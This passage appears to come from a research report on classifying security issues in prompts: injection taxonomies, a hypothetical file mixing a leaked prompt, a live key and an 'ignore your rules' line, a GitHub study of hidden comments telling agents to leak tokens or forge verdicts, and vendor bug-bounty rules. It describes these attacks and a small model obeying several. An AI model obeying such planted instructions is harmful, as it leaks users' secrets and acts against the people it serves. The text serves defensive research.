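| NIST, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | The attacker's aim and means | The user's task |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration | The order of events | The reason the text gave |

Even a published label can be disputed. Chang and colleagues call the attack related to the user's task because it used the same GitHub workflow. But when they labelled benchmarks, they treated booking a flight and booking a hotel as different topics. By that standard, publishing facts about a project's author seems unrelated to resolving an issue. They acknowledge that the boundary depends on how broadly one reads the task, and suggest that companies define it for their own products.

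The attack stole information through indirect injection, but Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy lists no attack types in the cell for that combination. They classify 45 of their 49 types of indirect injection as hijacking and the other four as service disruption, yet their audit places two benchmarks in that cell. They probably counted thefts by an agent as hijacking because the agent had to act. An annotator would need a clearer rule to know which row to use.

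OWASP's "excessive agency" is the only label in the table that points to the cause the discoverers emphasised, an agent with access to both public and private repositories. That cause matters when choosing a remedy. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its MCP server would check for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. This should stop many agents from publishing a key, but a credential scanner isn't designed to block private information in ordinary prose. Limiting the agent to one repository at a time would protect both keys and private information.

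Two schemes can both describe an attack accurately and still have very little in common. In a third published case, a user asked Claude to follow a PDF that contained encoded instructions to run a destructive command and a false claim that Claude was in a test environment. Damianakis and Psounis label this attack as instruction manipulation, obfuscation and scenario framing. Those labels cover the encoding and the false claim, but not the user's request. Chang and colleagues record the request and the fact that the text needed decoding, but not the false claim.

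### Labelling travel-bot.txt

The invented file travel-bot.txt is harder to classify because most of these schemes cover only attacks. The table shows how four of them would label its parts, assuming the key is live and the access is unauthorised.

| Part of the file | Damianakis and Psounis | Iyer and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | OWASP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied system prompt | None | Theft of information, if a user extracted it | None | Hidden context exposure |
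| Database key | None | None | Gap in security review | Hidden context exposure and sensitive information disclosure |
| Line telling models to ignore their rules | Instruction manipulation | Indirect injection, with an unclear target | Malicious prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Request for help getting into an email account | None | None, unless it uses a bypass technique | Policy-violating input | None |

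No scheme labels all four parts. Tian and colleagues come close, but they have no category for the copied prompt, because a well-written prompt can still be stolen. OWASP has no entry for the email request, because its list covers risks to an application and here the application's user is planning harm.

Chang and colleagues' scheme applies to the file only once someone specifies a user's task and a system. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the repository, the added line is a single, visible, readable and unconditional instruction. Whether its source is trusted depends on the assistant's settings. The intended effect is still unclear, because the line contains an instruction to ignore the model's rules but none about what to do instead.

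### Whether attackers outrun the categories

Damianakis and Psounis argue that a taxonomy of attack constructions can keep up with new attacks, even though attackers can reword, translate and combine instructions much faster than researchers can publish categories. Their reason is that an attacker can change the topic, the route and most of the words and still use the same construction. An attack can also have several labels, so a new combination doesn't need a new class. Six classes allow 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and the benchmark attacks already contain 41 of them. At the level of techniques, the attacks contain 631 different combinations, none of which required a new class.

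Damianakis and Psounis say they would add a class of attack to their taxonomy only if it met four conditions. It must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and it must not fit as a technique within an existing class. It must also appear in at least three independent sources, and a distinct type of defence must target it. They would merge two classes if models turned out to use a single decision to handle the parts of the text that those classes work through.

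To see whether six classes are enough, they mapped 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. None of the thirteen real incidents they examined used more than three classes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every injection contains an instruction, so an attack that fits no other class still counts as instruction manipulation. Earlier categories that don't describe how an attack is built fall outside the taxonomy. Under these rules, a seventh class could become necessary only if somebody noticed a new mechanism and decided that it deserved separate treatment. The same people proposed the six classes and did the mapping.

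In a further test that relied less on the researchers' judgment, a program sorted 4,663 benchmark templates into 33 groups by similarity, without using the labels. The groups' agreement with the labels scored 0.51, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored only 0.40, so the program's groups partly reflected how the attacks were built. But two templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques ended up in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs, so each benchmark's style influenced the grouping much more than shared techniques did.

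Iyer and colleagues' results suggest that detailed categories keep growing. They estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something to their taxonomy, but warn that this rate is approximate. The two findings are compatible, since six broad classes can stay the same for years while the list of specific techniques gets longer.

The reply therefore works for describing attacks, but it doesn't show that a defence against the known examples in a class will stop new ones. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the same forgery may work on one model and not another. They also found that much of the ingenuity in the thirteen incidents lay in how the attacks were delivered, such as in text hidden in a web page's code, and their classes deliberately exclude delivery. They suggest that testers could find weaknesses more efficiently by searching class by class instead of rewording known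 attacks at random. Comparing the two methods would be a good test of whether the classes are useful, but they haven't done this yet.

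## Labelling prompts found in public repositories

Most prompts in public repositories are harmless instructions for tasks such as writing advertisements, summarising articles and fixing code. Anyone looking for security issues has to find a few real cases among thousands of these. Because real cases are so rare, one unusual repository or one loose labelling rule can change the number of issues counted more than the real cases do.

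### What people keep in public

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 129 public datasets with more than 673 million entries, found on GitHub, on prompt-sharing websites, in conference papers and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The catalogue labels whole datasets by features such as publisher and purpose, so it doesn't show how many individual prompts contain a key or an attack.

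Many of these datasets are prompt collections, lists of instructions for readers to copy into a chatbot. Other repositories archive leaked system prompts, such as the four community collections that Patsakis and colleagues merged. Researchers also publish jailbreak datasets, which they often build from older ones, as Hong and colleagues did. Anyone who adds up several of these datasets may therefore count the same prompt more than once.

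Ordinary software projects contain prompts too. Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, used PromptSet, a dataset of 61,448 unique prompts from 20,598 Python projects on GitHub. Many were fragments, often only a few words long, and some entries contained no prompt at all. A fragment can mislead a labeller, because the missing text might contain a password or show that an alarming sentence was a quotation. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,500 unique prompts, all of them reusable instructions built into software. Some projects also keep a file of standing instructions for a coding assistant. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examined such files for the code editor Cursor.

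Developers also discuss prompts in bug reports. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorts security issues that developers reported in AI projects and puts 63 under model input and prompts and 48 under exposed data. The first group includes images altered to deceive a model, so not all 63 issues involve written prompts.

### Eight repositories out of 92

In *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) studied repositories that store prompts but no program code. They searched for the word "prompts" in the names and descriptions of repositories created between December 2021 and December 2023 with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). This produced 284 repositories, of which 92 contained a prompt. After discarding 720 prompts in other languages, they had 24,800 in English.

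The study measured the prompts' length, readability and spelling. More than half the prompts (55.2%) contained a spelling mistake, and marketing was the most common subject. The study didn't look for security issues, so its results can't show how common those issues are. But its description of the collection shows how easily a count of security issues could go wrong.

Eight of the 92 repositories held 90.8% of the prompts. The six largest, all general collections, held 88.8%, or about 3,670 each on average. If one of those six had been a jailbreak archive of that average size, a researcher counting prompts would have reported that 14.8% were jailbreaks, all from a single repository.

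Skew can also hide a problem. Twenty of the repositories contained prompts for particular applications, such as an AI tutor, with a median of one prompt per repository. A developer is more likely to leave a working key in a prompt like this than in one for writing marketing emails. If ten of the twenty had each contained one prompt with a live key, the problem would have affected 11% of the 92 repositories but only 0.04% of the 24,800 prompts. Anyone reporting such figures should therefore count by both repository and prompt, and give the share that comes from the largest source.

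Duplicates cause a related error. Li and colleagues found that 2,507 prompts (10.1%) were exact duplicates, 1,846 of them within a repository and 661 across repositories. People often change a few words of a well-known jailbreak such as DAN before reposting it, and exact matching would count each version as a new prompt.

A single source can greatly affect the total count. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,376 matches from a scan for suspicious patterns in nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The matches included 572 strings that looked like API keys, 6,128 references to system prompts and 5,105 attempts to manipulate other agents. One agent accounted for more than 8,000 matches, so leaving it out would cut the total by nearly a third.

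The same study gives as an example of prompt injection a post that described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it. The post could help someone cheat in a vote, but it is exploit code rather than a prompt injection because it doesn't override anyone's instructions to a model.

### What earlier studies have labelled

Published studies of public prompts usually cover one or two classes of security issue. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a codebook for several classes. A *skill* is a package that teaches an agent a task, typically a page of plain-language instructions with some code. The researchers sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a public marketplace and checked them for credential leaks.

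They define a leak as the exposure of a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose. For example, a weather skill leaks a key if it sends it to a stranger as well as to the weather service. The codebook lists nine types of credential, from API keys to the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, and excludes placeholders in example code. Each suspicious skill is labelled benign, vulnerable (the developer was careless) or malicious (the developer intended harm).

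A keyword search and an analysis of the text and code left 3,156 candidate skills. The researchers ran each one with fake credentials in an isolated environment, three times normally and three times with an injected instruction in something the skill would read, such as a web page. Of the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously, they judged 907 benign, 437 vulnerable and 83 malicious. In 237 of the vulnerable skills, the leak appeared mainly or only under attack, so someone reading the files without running the skills could have missed many of these.

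The number of credential problems depends heavily on the definition. Chen and colleagues found 520 skills that leaked credentials. Only 107 had a credential written into their files, while 352 printed secrets when they ran, usually because a developer had forgotten to remove a line used for testing. Agent software feeds printed output into the context window, so the secret ends up in the prompt even though nobody wrote it there. A labeller would find 107 embedded credentials from the files alone, but could find several times as many with the session logs.

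Broad category names can also inflate a count. The "access secrets" that Yang and colleagues found in 1.6% of leaked system prompts include private web addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so the share with embedded credentials may be lower.

These studies provide little evidence of how often ordinary collections contain jailbreaks or requests for unauthorised access. Jailbreak datasets can't provide that evidence, because their compilers went looking for jailbreaks.

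### Writing the codebook

To develop a codebook for all four classes (embedded credentials, unauthorised-access material, safety bypasses and leaked system prompts), a researcher first needs a sample. Of 500 prompts drawn at random from Li and colleagues' collection, about 454 would come from the eight largest repositories and 46 from the other 84. Taking up to 20 prompts from each repository would show much more of the variety. The researcher can still estimate each class's share of all prompts by giving more weight to prompts from large repositories.

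The researcher should next remove duplicates, first the exact copies and then the close ones, and keep a record of where each copy was, because copies matter for some questions. A key that appears in 50 places is one credential, but its owner has to deal with every copy. Chen and colleagues found that credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies of skills after the original developers had removed them.

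The researcher then decides what unit to classify. Slightly more than half of the repositories in Li and colleagues' study have several prompts in one file, so here too labels should apply to passages, and a passage can have more than one label. Labellers also need to know what else they may consult, such as the repository's description or its history, so that they are all labelling the same thing.

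The rules for each label should say what to include and what to leave out, and when to admit that the evidence is missing.

| Label | Include | Exclude | Mark as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded credential | A secret that a system accepts, or did accept until someone revoked it | Placeholders, keys meant for publication, and advice on where to store a key | Nobody can check the string without trying to log in |
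| Unauthorised-access material | A request for entry without permission, or the means of entry | General lessons, and tests with evidence of the owner's permission | The author only claims to have permission |
| Safety bypass | Text written to get past a safeguard | A plain request for forbidden help, or a description of an attack that doesn't reproduce it | The text's purpose is unclear |
| Leaked system prompt | Hidden instructions disclosed without the owner's consent | Prompts that the vendor published, and inventions | The only evidence is the uploader's word |

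The line in travel-bot.txt that tells models to ignore their rules would count as a safety bypass. A hidden, politely worded request to forward sales figures fits none of the four labels, so a researcher looking for prompt injections needs a fifth. A separate field should record whether somebody is using an attack, quoting it or storing it for research.

Two people should then label the same items without seeing each other's answers. It helps to start with a small pilot, as Chen and colleagues did when three of them labelled 150 skills and revised their categories until they agreed. Disputes in a pilot usually mean that a rule is missing. After adding the rule, the labellers need to recheck the earlier items, or those labels will follow different rules from the rest.

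Chen and colleagues had three people independently review all 1,427 suspicious skills to assign the final labels. When two reviewers disagreed, they resolved it by discussing it with the third. Agreement should be measured before this discussion, because afterwards it is close to perfect even if the labelling rules are poor.

A check by one person is much weaker evidence. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which presents a system that helps programmers manage prompts, describes a check in which the first author reviewed 100 labelled prompts and would accept the categories if fewer than five labels were wrong. That may be enough for sorting prompts by programming task. But if only three of the 100 prompts were security issues, a program that labelled every prompt harmless would make three mistakes and pass.

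### Two coders and a hundred prompts

Suppose two coders label 100 prompts as a security issue or not.

| | Second coder flags | Second coder clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder flags | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First coder clears | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 92 prompts, so their raw agreement, pₒ, is 0.92. Most of that comes from prompts that are obviously harmless. Two people who each flagged 12 prompts at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag a given prompt with probability 0.12 × 0.12, and both would clear it with probability 0.88 × 0.88, so the agreement expected by chance is

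pₑ = 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.0144 + 0.7744 = 0.789

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the coders achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.62

An agreement score of 0.62 barely counts as substantial on one common scale. It looks less impressive for finding security issues, because the coders agreed on only half of the 16 prompts that at least one of them flagged.

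Kappa also depends on how common the issues are. If the coders had both flagged 46 prompts and both cleared 46, with the same eight disagreements, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Researchers can therefore get a higher kappa by adding more suspicious prompts to a sample, without improving the rules.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the coders flag. Chance agreement here is 0.211, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211), or about 0.90. The coders' agreement score for the same 100 prompts is therefore 0.62 or 0.90, depending on the statistic.

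This difference appears in real data too. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had two people judge the installation guides of safety benchmarks, and got a kappa of 0.467 and an AC1 of 0.902. They explain the gap by saying that both judges rated 22 guides "Yes" and the other two were borderline, but those counts can't produce a kappa that high. All the reported statistics fit a table of 24 guides in which the judges agreed on 21 "Yes" ratings and one "No", and disagreed about two. The single shared "No" raises kappa from about zero to 0.467, so one rating can change kappa greatly when most answers are the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the four counts in the table, from which readers can calculate either statistic.

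A sample of 100 is also small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.87 for the kappa of 0.62, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from poor to excellent. Rare classes need a larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more suspicious items.

A labelling study should report agreement between labellers separately for each class, because an average can hide lower agreement on some classes. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, two of the researchers labelled 129 datasets. Their kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for five features, including publisher and subject, but only 0.61 for the kind of thinking a dataset was meant to draw on. Labellers may similarly agree more often about whether a string is a key than about whether a text's author meant to get past a safeguard.

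### Hidden text in 142.7 million GitHub items

The most thorough attempt to find attacks in public repositories is *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* by Nakibly and Babo (2026), who looked for text that AI agents receive but people reading GitHub can't see. Nearly all the text they found was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub doesn't display.

In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's coding tool Gemini CLI. It contained a hidden comment that the maintainers would not have seen. The comment told the agent that checks reports for duplicates to copy an access token to a place where a later step in the process might reveal it.

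Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million items from an archive going back to August 2025, which also covers comments. A program extracted the hidden text. Two OpenAI models, one after the other, then picked out what seemed aimed at AI agents, and people reviewed everything that remained.

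| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Not copied from a template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by human review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 7,890 items, or 60% of those the second model had kept. Many projects give contributors a form to fill in, and GitHub copies the form's hidden guidance into every new submission. If that guidance tells AI agents to identify themselves, each contributor appears to have hidden an instruction to an agent. Without the check, the study would have wrongly attributed hidden instructions to thousands of people.

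Nakibly and Babo looked for copied text by comparing each hidden passage with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. They counted a passage as copied if it matched a template passage exactly, if one contained the other and was at most twice its length, or if the two shared at least 85% of their combined distinct words. They did not remove text just because it appeared many times, since the repetition could be evidence of an attacker posting the same instruction in many places.

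The reviewers then sorted the findings by whom the text would harm. Text is an attack, no matter who wrote it, if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

| Category | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 43 | A fake note tells a project's agent to approve a report |
| Defensive text | 345 | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in the part meant for humans |
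| Content override | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Orchestration of a project's own agents | 1,519 | One agent leaves a note claiming a task so that others skip it |

Attacks made up about 2% of the findings and occurred in roughly one in 3.3 million items. A filter that treated every hidden instruction as an injection would therefore be wrong about 98% of the time on this set. Two-thirds of the findings came from projects steering their own agents.

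Defining attacks by their victims helps classify cases that authorship alone would misclassify. The lead developer of one project hid a coded instruction in its README, the introductory page that visitors read, telling visitors' AI models to buy a cryptocurrency token. This was an attack even though the developer owned the page. The reviewers excluded attacks that developers planted in their own repositories to test their own agents, because such tests harm nobody.

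Security tests on other people's projects were harder to classify. The reviewers excluded a test if it was clearly labelled as one and couldn't do harm, for example because it sent data to an address that can't receive any. If an item asked the agent to run commands and was merely labelled as a test, they counted it as an attack, because an attacker could use the same label. They also counted six items that sent data to services popular with security researchers, since those services can receive real secrets. Other researchers might reasonably exclude some of these, and Nakibly and Babo published a note on every finding so that readers can check the decisions.

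The models were poor at recognising attacks. Human reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second model labelled as attacks and that survived the template check. Another 101 were notes to a project's own agents, whose commanding tone resembles an attack. The other 11 real attacks carried the label "content override". Relying on the model's attack label would therefore have produced a count about 24 times the real number, while missing about a quarter of the real attacks.

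A keyword search did no better. Nakibly and Babo compiled 3,721 phrases typical of injections and searched a month of GitHub items. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Nearly half of the false alarms (53) were ordinary English that happened to match, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions, and 12 were tests of filters. The rest included checklists, games and notices against AI. In their conclusion, Nakibly and Babo describe all 116 as people discussing, quoting or testing prompt injection, but discussion and testing account for only about a third in their own breakdown.

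Sorting findings by category also keeps a rise in the total from being mistaken for a rise in attacks. Between June and September 2026, findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, mostly because of projects coordinating their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Eleven of the June attacks were copies of the same bait, which one account posted in its own repositories.

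The 43 attacks are a minimum, because the study covers only hidden text and the human reviewers never saw anything the models had wrongly discarded. The study would have missed the attack on GitHub's MCP server, for example, because the instructions were in plain view. A second person independently labelled 243 of the reviewed items, including all 43 attacks, but the paper doesn't give their rate of agreement.

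Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks on five current models with simulated tools. Four models never obeyed, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, obeyed eight attacks in full or in part. It obeyed four of the eight attempts to forge an agent's verdict. Projects have reason to worry if they use small models like Luna, which are a natural choice for agents that must read every new report.

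### Attack text kept for research

A repository that stores attacks for research can be a hazard even if nobody has aimed them at a target. Chu and colleagues examined the stored results of JailbreakBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests. They found 1,803 responses from four models to five kinds of attack, 940 of them marked as successful. The successful ones included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, all in ordinary text files. The repository had no harmful-content warning or access restrictions. The accompanying paper discusses the ethical issues, but people can download the files without seeing it.

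JailbreakBench is typical in this respect. Of the 31 safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied, only 6% had ethical guidance in their repositories, and none of the six on prompt injection did. The danger from these files is probably modest, because the four models are old and much of the content would be easy to write without help. Omitting such guidance would matter more if the responses came from a model that can write working exploits.

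Keeping such collections open lets other researchers check published results and lets developers test their defences against the same attacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of requests for malicious code and lists several as freely downloadable, including AdvBench and ASTRA.

Researchers have to apply to Young and Moody for access to their prompt bank, and a person approves each request. The licence for their larger collection also forbids using it to train a system whose main purpose is to write malware. These measures may deter casual misuse, but they can't hide the prompts, which all come from collections that others had already published. They mainly limit access to a cleaned and sorted copy in one place.

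Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their release could make safeguards easier to bypass. They also point out that public availability doesn't remove concerns about privacy, consent or copyright. A jailbreak dataset may contain a real person's name or a passage from a private system prompt, and merging datasets can spread that text further.

Attack text can also spread unintentionally. Nakibly and Babo found a well-known jailbreak, encoded in invisible characters, in lists of recommended repositories. The programs that generated these lists had copied the jailbreak from repositories' descriptions. A labeller would be right to label the copied passage as a jailbreak, but not to call the list's owner an attacker.

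GitHub's rules treat these kinds of content differently. In 2021, after a dispute over its removal of a researcher's Microsoft Exchange exploit, GitHub revised its policy to allow "dual-use" material for security research. The policy forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware to victims. It also asks owners to identify potentially harmful research material, typically in the README. Chu and colleagues found this kind of warning missing.

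The usual way to get a leaked system prompt removed is to send a copyright notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The sender must identify the work and declare a good-faith belief that its use is unauthorised, and the person who posted it can object. Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so a company may have little claim over a paraphrase or a short list of functional instructions. GitHub has a separate process for private information such as passwords and access tokens. For travel-bot.txt, the agency would need to revoke the key and could send a copyright notice about the copied prompt. The line telling models to ignore their rules might well be allowed to stay.

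## Which reports vendors and vulnerability registers accept

A researcher who finds travel-bot.txt could report it to the travel agency, to the company whose model runs the booking assistant, or to the CVE Program. Each would probably care about a different part of the file. An accepted report can lead to a CVE number, a fix or a payment, but it can lead to one without the others. OpenAI (2026), for example, offers to pay for some reports that don't meet its own criteria for a security vulnerability. If a report is refused, the researcher usually gets nothing, and the problem may never enter a public record.

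### What a report has to show

Companies word their rules differently, but most decisions depend on four questions:

- Did the attacker cross a boundary between two parties, for example by getting another user's data?
- Is there a particular product that somebody can repair?
- Does the same thing happen when the vendor tries it?
- Is there any harm beyond an odd or offensive answer?

In its current severity table for AI systems, Microsoft gives the most weight to whether an attack crosses the boundary between parties. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft also rates making a model reveal another user's confidential input as Important, but it doesn't consider revealing the service's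 own system prompt a vulnerability.

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain why Google refuses jailbreak reports. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google may never be able to fix them all. OpenAI has taken a similar view. Yang and colleagues quote its policy, which describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

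OpenAI has the most explicit rule on how often an attack must work. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, accepts a third-party prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time and makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. Rude language and information that anyone could easily find with a search engine don't count as harm.

A useful report has to describe the victim's task and the system as well as the attack text because, as Chang and colleagues argue, the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. A researcher who reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 sent the exact prompts, the steps to reproduce the result, videos and a list of assumptions about the setting.

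### The rules for each class

The table compares published rules for the four classes of security issue in a prompt and lists jailbreaks separately from injections. The Google column combines the company's first AI criteria (Google, 2023), the 2024 explanation by Brown and Jaycox, and the October 2025 rules as described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft's table has no date, but a copy from June 2026 exists.

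| Class | Microsoft (2026 copy) | Google (2023–2025) | OpenAI (March 2026) | CVE rules (2026) and CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A vulnerability, rated by its effect | Outside the 2025 reward rules, though Google wants to hear about it | Accepted if it harms a victim and works at least half the time | Eligible for a CVE number if a product is at fault; CWE-1427 covers the general type |
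| Jailbreak | A content issue, with no severity rating | Outside the reward rules since 2023 | Outside the public programme | Eligible only if it crosses a boundary the product should enforce |
| System prompt leak | Not a vulnerability | Accepted in 2023 only if the prompt held sensitive information | Not listed by name, but leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information count | Eligible only if it harms security |
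| Embedded credential | Not listed | Can make a prompt leak eligible under the 2023 criteria | Not listed | CWE-798 and CWE-522 |
| Request for intrusion help | A harmful answer may be a content issue | Out of scope in 2023 if other tools could already do the job | Out of scope unless it shows a real safety or abuse impact | The request itself isn't a flaw in a product |

Google's exclusion of prompt injection may not contradict Microsoft's rule, because SecurityWeek describes the excluded problems as content-related. Google may exclude only cases in which the attacker just changes what the model writes, and still accept reports of data theft that begins with an injection. Microsoft (2025) lists indirect injection among the AI vulnerabilities reported to it, and names the theft of users' data as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of such attacks.

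Vendors disagree about whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) based the severity of a leak on how confidential the prompt was. The current version of the classification excludes such reports, although a column heading still refers to the classification of "system prompts/user input". Microsoft's new position is close to OWASP's view that a system prompt isn't a secret. Alibaba and Baidu gave Yang and colleagues bounty acknowledgements and medium-severity ratings for leaks they reported. This may be because both companies host prompts that belong to other developers, who are affected when those prompts leak.

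The right recipient for a report of an embedded credential is usually whoever can cancel the key. Yang and colleagues found a popular travel-planning application, much like travel-bot.txt, whose developer had written a key for the Amap mapping service into the system prompt. The model's maker can't fix that, but the developer can replace the key, and Amap might also be able to block the old one.

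These rules are hardest to apply to a request for help with an intrusion, because nothing is broken until the model answers. Microsoft has a content category called "Malicious Uses" for answers that greatly reduce the effort or skill someone needs to do harm. It decides whether to investigate partly by how detailed the answer is and how easily people could find the information elsewhere. Google's 2023 criteria gave finding a vulnerability in open-source software as an example of something out of scope, because public analysis tools could already do it. That example is outdated, because a model today may find flaws that those tools miss, and the same rule would then no longer exclude the report.

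### When somebody does pay for a jailbreak

OpenAI also runs private campaigns for jailbreaks that lead to particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work from a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would get $10,000.

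These terms avoid most of the problems that Brown and Jaycox describe. The prize goes to the first prompt that passes a fixed test, so judges don't have to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. They also don't have to estimate the harm of each entry, because OpenAI chose the questions in advance. OpenAI is paying to learn whether a universal jailbreak exists, so it doesn't need to believe that it can fix every jailbreak. Google planned something similar in 2024, with grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks outside its normal reward scheme.

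Public registers sometimes list jailbreaks too. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a vulnerability note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. Such a note lets one researcher warn many vendors at once, which is useful even if none of them would call the jailbreak a vulnerability in its own product.

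### 295 advisories about open-source software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied reports that had already passed these tests. GitHub keeps a public database of security advisories about open-source packages, software that programmers install and build on. The researchers searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295, affecting 133 packages.

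A keyword can appear in an advisory about software that has little to do with language models, so the researchers checked what each package was for. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, were mainly for running or managing language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often support such systems, and 33, with 35 advisories, were unrelated. They then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 in the first two groups. Two of them independently labelled each advisory using OWASP's 2025 list, with more than one label where necessary.

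| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Before the labellers discussed their differences, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.95. As with the hundred prompts, the gap probably arises because most categories don't apply to most advisories. The paper gives these figures only for all the categories together, so readers can't tell whether the labellers agreed as well about prompt injection as about supply chains.

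Of the 100 advisories, 63 had one label and 37 had several. The researchers must have labelled at least eight "miscellaneous", which they used when none of OWASP's ten categories fitted. The paper doesn't report how many got that label, but the minimum follows from its other figures. The ten categories account for 136 labels. Seven advisories combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, and the other 30 with several labels had at least two each, so these 37 had at least 81 of the 136. That leaves at most 55 for the 63 advisories with one label, which is at least eight too few.

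At least 13 of the 18 prompt injection cases also involved improper output handling or excessive agency. In one case, an attacker's prompt influenced the values a model passed to a tool, and the software sent those values on to be run as commands without checking them properly.

### A label for the code and none for the model

GitHub's advisories also give a CWE entry for the type of flaw. The 295 advisories used 99 entries, and the most common were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. All three are old problems, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding flaw specific to language models.

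One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a package for adding language models to text-processing software. An attacker could put code into a template that the package used to build prompts, and the package would run that code. The advisory is correctly labeled CWE-94, for code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack went through a prompt, and GitHub's format has no field to record that a model was involved. Anyone who counted injections by CWE entry alone would miss cases like this.

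A programmer repairing spacy-llm can still use the CWE-94 label for its original purpose, which is to identify unsafe code. OWASP's categories are more useful for deciding which defences an AI agent needs. Shifat and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

MITRE's list has an entry for the failure behind prompt injection, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". No OWASP category was paired with CWE-1427 four or more times in the sample. The entries that most often accompanied prompt injection were command injection (5) and cross-site scripting (4), in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script. Advisory writers apparently tended to name the defect that caused the damage rather than the prompt injection that let the attacker reach it.

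### What a zero for leaked prompts means

A count of zero in a sample of 100 doesn't prove that the other 160 advisories contained no leaks. Suppose that K of the 260 were about system prompt leakage. The chance of drawing none of them is

Pr(0) = (160/260) × (159/259) × … , with K factors

The chance is 5.2% for K = 6 and 3.2% for K = 7. At the usual 95% level, the result rules out seven or more but not six, so leakage accounts for no more than about 2% of the advisories in this set.

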